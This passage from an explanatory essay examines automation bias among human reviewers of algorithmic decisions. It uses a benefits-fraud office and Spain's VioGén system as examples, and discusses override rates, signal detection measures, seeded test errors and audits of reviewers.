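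People also tend to dislike the designs that help them. In the experiment with meals, participants found the forcing designs more complex, and participants who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. The radiologists who decided first rated the AI as less useful. A manager who picked the screen staff said they liked would probably pick the one that shows the score first.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, looked for a form of cognitive forcing that takes less effort. Their 214 participants used AI for writing tasks and had to review its plan for each one. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, others had to consider how the outcome would change if a step were different, some did both, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing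 mental effort. Asking both kinds of question may have been no better or even worse. Participants, however, thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

For the benefits office, a question about assumptions might be "What has to be true for this €800 to be undeclared income?" The two payslips would have to be for separate pay, which the officer can check. However, a plan for a piece of writing is very different from a fraud flag, and none of these experiments lasted for months. After a few thousand flags, an officer might type "nothing unexplained" as automatically as they once clicked "approve".

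Some people may also benefit less than others. Buçinca and colleagues grouped participants by how much they enjoyed mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient. But only those who enjoyed effort became significantly better at the whole task, which also included choosing the best replacement. Their performance rose from 2 to 11 per cent.

### Cases that break the routine

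The view-first screen hides the score, but the officer still knows that the software flagged the claimant, because only flagged claims reach the queue. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens proposes mixing in randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, which would remove this clue.

Suppose the officer's daily 100 cases consist of 80 flagged claims and 20 random unflagged ones, and the officer can't tell which are which. Eight of the flags are wrong and nearly all of the unflagged claims are in order, so the officer should clear the claimant in about 28 cases instead of ten. Innocent explanations would be more common, which may make them easier to recognise. Checking the unflagged claims might also uncover a fraud that the software missed.

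The method has drawbacks. An officer may recognise the unflagged claims because their figures match, in which case the software has to hide its verdict on all 100 cases. The officer also spends a fifth of the day on people nobody suspects, and an officer who expects fraud may wrongly stop one of these people's payments. The Dutch authority notes, in discussing requests for more information, that further investigation can weigh heavily on a person. An office could reduce these risks by using only documents already in the file for the random cases and requiring a second opinion before acting against any of those claimants.

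The authority also suggests regularly having reviewers decide cases without the algorithm, and the EDPS checklist recommends occasionally testing staff this way. This exercises the officer's own judgement, but a real claimant bears the risk of a mistake. If officers get 80 cases in 100 right alone and 96 with the software, as in the earlier figures, five unaided decisions a day would produce about one error a day, compared with one every five days with the software. The authority can avoid much of this harm by comparing the officer's decision with the software's before sending any letter.

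Control questions take less work to introduce than some other changes. Officers can tick a box marked "I have read the documents" without opening the file, but they need the file to answer a question such as "Which employer paid the claimant in March?" If the question never changes, though, officers will learn to look at one line and skip the rest.

Of these proposals, varying the presentation needs the most care. The authority suggests that instead of one general risk score, a screen could sometimes name the particular risk, such as theft, burglary or vandalism, or explain the concern without giving a score. Reviewers then have to think about what they are reading. Security warnings similarly held people's attention better when their appearance changed. But a benefits officer who reacts differently to a new presentation affects a claimant, whereas a computer user who reacts differently to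 a new warning mostly affects their own machine.

The authority warns organisations to ensure equal treatment, because the way a case is presented can change the decision. Suppose officers review 200 claimants with equivalent files, and see "fraud risk 87" for half of them and "€400 difference in March wages" for the rest. If they stop payments in 95 cases with the score and 85 with the description, ten people have lost their income because of the wording. The order of a list can also matter. The authority gives the example of sorting people alphabetically by place, which could make someone from Amsterdam more likely to be investigated than someone from Zoetermeer.

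An office can limit this danger by varying the control questions and the order of the documents while keeping the facts and the severity of the wording the same. It can also assign the versions at random and compare the outcomes, but by then the first claimants will have received their decisions. The draft guide cites no experiments that test its proposals for countering routine, so it is unclear whether the gain in attention would justify even a small inequality.

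### Explanations that reviewers can check

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help reviewers notice when a system's reasons are bad, as designers often hope. According to the EDPS, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people valued AI explanations most when the task was difficult, the explanation was simple and they had something to gain, such as money. Their study suggests that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias. But the EDPS also cites Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that explanations can increase over-reliance. One possible reason, according to Buçinca and colleagues, is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without examining its content.

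These findings are compatible if what matters is whether the explanation makes checking easier. Compare two reasons that the benefits software might give for its flag:

- "Two wage entries of €400 from the same employer, same pay period."
- "High risk because of income pattern, household type and previous contact."

With the wage entries, the officer can go straight to the two payslips. The officer cannot check the general reasons against anything in the file, so those reasons can only make the flag more or less convincing. The experiment with clinicians choosing antidepressants fits this account. The EDPS reports that their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

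An explanation that reviewers can check can still mislead them if it does not describe how the system reached its answer. Barot cites a 2024 study in which Jin and colleagues tested a model on medical cases with images. The model's diagnoses were often right, sometimes more often than physicians', but it had trouble interpreting the images and so gave faulty reasons for correct answers. A reviewer who rejects a diagnosis because its explanation is bad may therefore reject a correct one.

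Later work suggests that the effect of an explanation depends heavily on what the reviewer does with it. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made predictions of diabetes more accurate. But an explanation can also undo the benefit of deciding first. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some participants answered first and then saw an argument for the AI's choice over their own. They followed wrong advice about as often as people who had seen an ordinary explanation from the start. The researchers suggest that an argument that directly addresses a person's own answer is especially persuasive. Once the benefits officer has entered "nothing unexplained", the screen should show the software's evidence without any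 argument against the officer's view.

### When does a confidence score help?

A confidence score is the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be right. The EDPS checklist asks for one with every output. It is useful only if it separates good outputs from bad ones, as in this invented set of 100 flags:

| Confidence shown | Flags | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 8 |
| 97.5% | 80 | 2 |

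An officer who read only the 20 doubtful files could find up to eight of the ten wrong flags in a fifth of the time. If the software showed 90 per cent for every flag, the figure would be equally accurate on average but would not help the officer choose which files to read.

Even if confidence scores are good, officers who learn to skip high-confidence flags will miss the mistakes among them. The software may give a high score to its flag on the payslip and its corrected copy, for example, because a €400 difference looks so clear. A score near 100 can also anchor the officer's judgement, which is a reason to show it only after the officer has recorded a view.

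Experiments on showing people the AI's confidence have also had mixed results. *First Impressions* cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people match their trust to the model's reliability. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between a version of their task in which the AI gave its confidence whenever this was low and a version in which it did not. Barot warns that AI systems' confidence scores are not always reliable. An organisation should therefore compare the scores with known results from its own cases before staff rely on them.

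### Do two reviewers catch more than one?

Under the four-eyes principle, a second person checks a decision before it takes effect. The EDPS describes a sequential version, in which one reviewer decides and the other confirms or challenges the decision, and a parallel version, in which both assess the case without knowing what the other thinks. The checklist recommends independent review by more than one person for decisions with legal effects or a high impact, with a set procedure for resolving disagreements.

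A second reviewer helps less when both officers use the same file and software, because they tend to miss the same things. Suppose each officer misses 30 per cent of wrong flags. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same flag in only 9 per cent of cases (0.3 × 0.3). But suppose 20 per cent of wrong flags are impossible to spot because the tax data in the file are out of date, and only the officers' other misses are independent. Each officer still misses 30 per cent overall, but both miss the same flag in about 21 per cent of cases.

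Reviewers may also put in less effort because they expect a colleague to catch their mistakes. If that raised each officer's miss rate from 30 to 55 per cent, the pair would miss 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30 per cent, the same as one officer working alone.

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flying task. All of them had an automated aid that sometimes failed. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the aid did not report, and as likely to follow its directions when other instruments contradicted them. This seriously challenges the assumption that a second person makes a decision safe. The result alone does not establish whether crew members shared the same bias or left the checking to each other.

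The evidence from crews is also less relevant to parallel review, because crew members work together and can influence each other. A benefits officer who doesn't see a colleague's decision can't be influenced by it, though both officers may still anchor on the same red score. Influence is more likely when officers review in sequence, because the second sees a colleague's approval as well as the software's verdict. For a stopped benefit, where a few hours' delay does little harm, parallel review on view-first screens is the better choice.

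Having two officers review every flag also halves the number they get through. If each can review 74 flags properly in a day, they get through 74 together instead of 148 separately. More fraud also goes undetected if payments stop only when both officers agree. If each wrongly clears 5 per cent of dishonest claimants and their mistakes are independent, together they would clear nearly 10 per cent.

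Barot describes a less laborious arrangement in which a person and an AI assess the case independently and someone else settles any disagreement, ideally without knowing which view came from the AI. If the officer disagreed with eight flags in 100, a colleague would have to look at only those eight. But this would miss every error on which the officer and the software agreed. It would also bring back the one-sided scrutiny that discouraged Polish counsellors, because officers would have their work checked only when they disagreed with the software. Sending the colleague a random selection of the agreed cases as well would reduce both problems, though it would add a few files a day.

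## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers still check?

A benefits authority that has given its officers fewer cases or a new screen will want to know whether they now read the files. The override rate is the easiest figure to obtain, because the software already records each time an officer rejects its recommendation. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests tracking it, but only as a starting point for investigation. Others have drawn firmer conclusions from a low override rate, for example about VioGén, which the Spanish police use to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner.

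### What does VioGén's 95 per cent count?

In the VioGén system, a police officer fills in a form about a woman's case, covering matters such as threats, weapons and jealousy. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which determines how much protection the woman gets. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reports in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers keep the assigned level in 95 per cent of cases, and concludes that they treat it as more than a recommendation.

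The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid in Madrid, whom the VioGén software rated as low risk in 2022. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. The same article says VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall, so officers may often have good reason to follow its ratings.

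Eticas had no access to the system's data and took the 95 per cent figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. The police have since adopted new versions of the form, and the share of active cases at the lowest risk level fell from 68 per cent in 2015 to 45 per cent in 2021. The figure therefore describes how officers responded to an older system that gave different ratings.

In one passage, Eticas also writes that 95 per cent of police officers chose not to alter the score, which is different from officers leaving 95 per cent of scores unaltered. If 100 officers each rate 20 women and each changes one rating, 95 per cent of the ratings stay the same, but every officer has disagreed with the software. In Poland, nearly half of the counsellors had corrected a profile at least once, although they changed fewer than one profile in a hundred.

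Moreover, officers could raise a rating but not lower it. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the software rates 50 women too low and 100 too high. Even an officer with perfect judgement can correct only the 50 low ratings, leaving 95 per cent of all ratings unchanged. Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the Interior Ministry's rules for the new version, VioGén-2, keeps this restriction.

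Officers can also influence the rating before the software calculates it. The 2025 rules tell them to compare the woman's account with other sources, such as witnesses and documents, and let them redo the first form until they send their report to the court. An officer who distrusts a low rating might question a neighbour, learn of an earlier threat and fill in the form again, which could raise the rating without an override. This checking matters because the answers can be unreliable. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) reports that Eticas found more than 80 per cent of the women it interviewed had been in shock or terror that made the questions hard to understand.

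Martínez Cristóbal nevertheless treats the 5 per cent of changed ratings as evidence that officers submit to the machine, and attributes this largely to overwork and to the extra reports they must write when they disagree. Both could plausibly cause deference, but a low override rate does not show that officers deferred. The EDPS makes a similar inference about Durham Constabulary in England, whose officers used software to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. It calls the case a classic example of automation bias because officers frequently followed the software's recommendation, but they may instead have read the cases and agreed with it.

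### Two offices with the same override rate

To tell deference from agreement, an organisation needs to know how many outputs were wrong. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 outputs and override 50 of them. In Office C, the system makes 50 errors and the reviewers catch them all. In Office D, it makes 200 errors and the reviewers override at random, so they catch 10 errors and overturn 40 correct outputs.

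| | Office C | Office D |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 200 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 50 | 10 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 0 | 230 |

Office D would have made fewer mistakes without reviewers, since the system alone was wrong 200 times. Both offices had an override rate of 5 per cent, so nobody could tell them apart from that figure alone.

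Offices C and D differ in the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch and the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. In Office C, reviewers catch every wrong output and overturn no correct ones. In Office D, they catch 5 per cent of wrong outputs and overturn 5 per cent of correct ones. The override rate depends on both shares and on how often the system is wrong, so nobody can calculate the share of errors caught from the override rate alone.

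The EDPS checklist includes both the error detection rate and override frequency as possible performance indicators, but only the error detection rate would make a sensible target. If managers required officers to override 5 per cent of flags, officers could comply by rejecting every twentieth flag unread, as in Office D.

Asking reviewers whether they trust the software would not show whether they still check its output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish trust from overreliance, which they treat as something people do, such as adopting a wrong output. People may also rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as saving time or avoiding risk.

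Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that a language model's output can be partly right. If a model summarises a claimant's file in ten sentences and gets one wrong, an officer who only corrects a comma has changed the output without catching the error. An organisation that uses such summaries has to count corrected facts instead of edited documents.

### Separating ability from willingness

A reviewer may miss errors because they cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones, or because they notice a problem but are reluctant to overrule the system. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, measures the two separately:

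*d′* = z(*h*) − z(*f*)

*c* = −½ × [z(*h*) + z(*f*)]

Here, *d′* measures the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and *c* measures reluctance to overrule. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, 16 per cent about −1 and 2.3 per cent about −2. (At exactly 0 or 100 per cent the formulas give no finite value, so analysts usually make a small adjustment to the counts.)

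Take three officers whose software is wrong in one flag in ten:

| | Errors caught (*h*) | Correct flags overturned (*f*) | Ability (*d′*) | Reluctance (*c*) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 23% |
| Ben | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 | 7% |
| Carla | 16% | 16% | 0 | 1 | 16% |

Anna and Ben are equally good at telling wrong flags from right ones, but Ben needs stronger evidence before rejecting one. Carla cannot tell the difference at all, yet she overrides more than twice as often as Ben. A manager who judged the three by override rates would worry most about Ben.

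The measures also suggest different remedies. If Ben fears blame for rejecting a correct flag, protection from reprisals could help. It would do little for Carla, who may need training, more information or time to open the file. Ben's reluctance may be justified, since the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

An authority cannot tell from these measures how an officer reached a decision. Suppose Ben judges half of the files perfectly and approves the rest without opening them. He would catch 50 per cent of the errors and overturn almost no correct flags. A careful officer who demands strong evidence could have similar results. To tell the two apart, the authority also has to know whether the officer opened the files.

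### Planting errors with known answers

Measuring *h* and *f* requires cases with a known right answer, which seeded errors provide. Airport security has used this idea for years in a method called Threat Image Projection. While a screener examines X-ray images of real luggage, software occasionally inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb. The software records whether the screener reports the threat, then displays a message saying that the item was artificial.

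An airport can use the inserted images to measure how often a screener finds such items. It is harder to establish whether the images also make the screener better at finding real weapons, because real weapons are so rare that there are very few to count. The letter searches by Becker and colleagues suggest that the images might help, but mainly with finding items like the ones inserted. In the benefits office, planting mix-ups between people with the same name may therefore not teach officers to notice late payslips.

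An organisation can repeatedly introduce misleading data or outputs and check whether the reviewer disagrees with them, a method Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls "mystery shopping". The EDPS checklist similarly recommends regular "anomaly injections" and recording each operator's accuracy and speed.

A benefits authority could run such a test as follows:

1. An experienced officer uses past appeals to choose several kinds of error, including rare ones.
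2. The officer creates fictional claimants with complete files. In some the flag is wrong, and in others it is right.
3. The software mixes these cases into the daily queue without marking them.
4. After the reviewer decides, the software stops the case before it can send a letter or change a payment.
5. The reviewer learns the right answer and sees which document contained it.

The test must include correct flags, because an officer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The wrong flags must contain an error that is visible in the file, because the employers are fictional and officers cannot call them to check. The test therefore does not measure whether officers can discover that the tax data themselves are out of date.

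Planted cases take time. An officer who spends 20 minutes on each of 30 planted errors a month uses ten of their 150 working hours. Planting can still be worth the time when an error is rare. If one flag in 1,000 contains a name mix-up, an officer who handles 2,000 flags a month sees about two. Three planted mix-ups would raise that to about five.

### How much can thirty tests prove?

Suppose an officer catches 18 of 30 seeded errors, or 60 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 42 to 75 per cent, so the officer's usual catch rate could be below half or as high as three quarters. A colleague who catches 22 of 30 has an interval of about 56 to 86 per cent. The intervals overlap so much that the authority has no good grounds for calling the colleague more careful.

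Changes in one person's performance over time are also hard to detect. If the same officer caught 24 of 30 tests in the first month and 18 of 30 in the sixth, the catch rate would appear to have fallen by 20 percentage points. With so few tests, the real change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 43 points to a slight improvement. With 100 tests in each month and the same percentages, the fall would probably be between 8 and 32 points.

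Results for a whole office are more precise than those for one officer. If 20 officers each face 30 seeded errors and together catch 360 of the 600, the interval for their catch rate narrows to about 56 to 64 per cent, though it would be somewhat wider if the officers differed much from one another. Similarly, Anthropic gave each tester a single dangerous command, which was enough to estimate how often the group refused but not how careful any one person was.

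### Auditing real decisions

Seeded errors measure whether officers notice the mistakes that somebody thought to plant. An auditor has to re-examine real cases to find unexpected mistakes. The EDPS checklist suggests sampling a fixed share of the decision logs, such as 10 per cent, and including different types of outcome.

In the sixth month, the benefits officer approves about 1,960 flags and rejects 40. A simple 10 per cent sample would contain only about four rejections, so it is better to examine all 40 and a random tenth of the approvals. Suppose the auditor finds that 36 of the rejections were right and 16 of the 196 sampled approvals were wrong. This suggests about 160 wrong approvals in the whole month. The software would have made about 196 errors in total, of which the officer caught 36, or 18 per cent. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true share is probably between 13 and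 26 per cent.

An authority that analysed only the overrides would have seen an officer who was right nine times out of ten. An audit has to include the approvals as well, because they contain the errors the officer missed. Reading all 236 files at four and a half minutes each takes nearly 18 hours, or more than two working days for each officer. That is expensive, but the audit also lets the authority restore payments it stopped by mistake.

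The auditor should form a view before seeing the software's score or the officer's decision, because either can pull the auditor's judgement towards it. For some sampled cases, the auditor would also need to ring the employer or write to the claimant, in case the tax record in the file is out of date.

The EDPS also wants organisations to document how often operators agree with one another. When most decisions go the same way, high agreement does not show that operators are checking. Two officers who each approve 98 per cent of flags at random, without reading them, will agree in about 96 per cent of cases (0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02).

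### Review times, complaints and length of service

Records of review times are most useful for identifying very short reviews. For example, an officer who approves a flag in three seconds has not read four payslips. Long review times prove less, since people whose minds wander can also be slow. A record of which documents the officer opened is better evidence, although someone can open a document without taking it in.

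Average review times can hide a failure to check. Suppose an officer approves 90 flags in five seconds each and spends 20 minutes on each of the other ten. The average is about two minutes, which might look like quick but genuine review of every file. The authority would need to look at the spread of times to see that the officer reads only one file in ten. If managers set targets for review times, officers could leave files open while they did something else.

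Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advises organisations to track complaints, objections and requests for human intervention. Each successful complaint about a stopped payment identifies a case where a reviewer wrongly approved the decision to stop it. Because many people never complain, the total is only a minimum count of wrong approvals. Complaints may fall because reviewers are checking better, or only because a new letter explains the right to object less clearly.

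Comparing officers by length of service can suggest whether checking declines, but only if the groups are otherwise similar. Suppose ten officers start together, five who catch 90 per cent of errors and five who catch 50 per cent, so the average is 70 per cent. If the careful five resign because they cannot meet their targets, the average falls to 50 per cent, although nobody has become less careful. Managers may also give the hardest cases to experienced staff, which would make them look worse. An authority can avoid both problems by following the same officers over time and giving each one comparable seeded errors in random order.

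### Can an organisation test reviewers without harming anyone?

Seeded errors might affect a real person. The EDPS recommends them only where they neither affect individuals nor impair operators' performance. Altering a real claimant's file would be reckless, because a fault in the software could let the false flag through and stop that person's payments. Fictional claimants reduce this danger, but the authority must remove them from its statistics and from any data it uses to improve the software, and must allow for the time they take from real cases.

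In some work, adding even fictional cases to the live queue would be irresponsible. For example, a police officer who spends an hour on an invented victim may keep a real one waiting. Officers could instead assess closed cases in separate sessions, with identifying details removed. They would know they were being tested and would probably try harder than usual, so the results would reflect their ability more than their daily habits.

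Staff may also learn to recognise planted cases. A fictional claimant's file might be unusually tidy, or lack the scanned letters that build up over the years. An officer could then catch the planted errors while approving real flags without reading them. The authority can detect this by comparing the share of planted errors that officers catch with the share of real errors that an audit suggests they catch. If the figures are 80 per cent and 18 per cent, officers have probably learned to spot the tests, or the planted errors are too easy.

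Telling staff that some cases are tests, without saying which, is fairer than testing them in secret and may keep them alert. It also fits the GDPR, under which a record linking missed errors or review times to an officer is that officer's personal data. The authority must have a legal basis for keeping the record, explain its purpose and collect no more than that purpose requires. Consent is rarely a good basis, because employees can hardly refuse their employer. National employment law may add duties, such as consulting staff representatives.

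Monitoring can also discourage the disagreement that the authority wants to measure. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says organisations can help prevent this through how they conduct and communicate about monitoring, and also suggests giving reviewers feedback on their accuracy. Examining approvals as closely as rejections would remove the one-sided pressure to approve.

An authority could show individual results only to the officer they belong to and give managers the results for the whole office. This would work less well in a team of three, where managers can often guess who missed what. An officer who has stopped reading files might also get no help, unless the authority sets out in advance when a supervisor may look at individual records, for example after a month in which the officer opened almost no payslips. Otherwise, managers lose little by not seeing individual scores, since 30 tests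 are too few to rank officers reliably.
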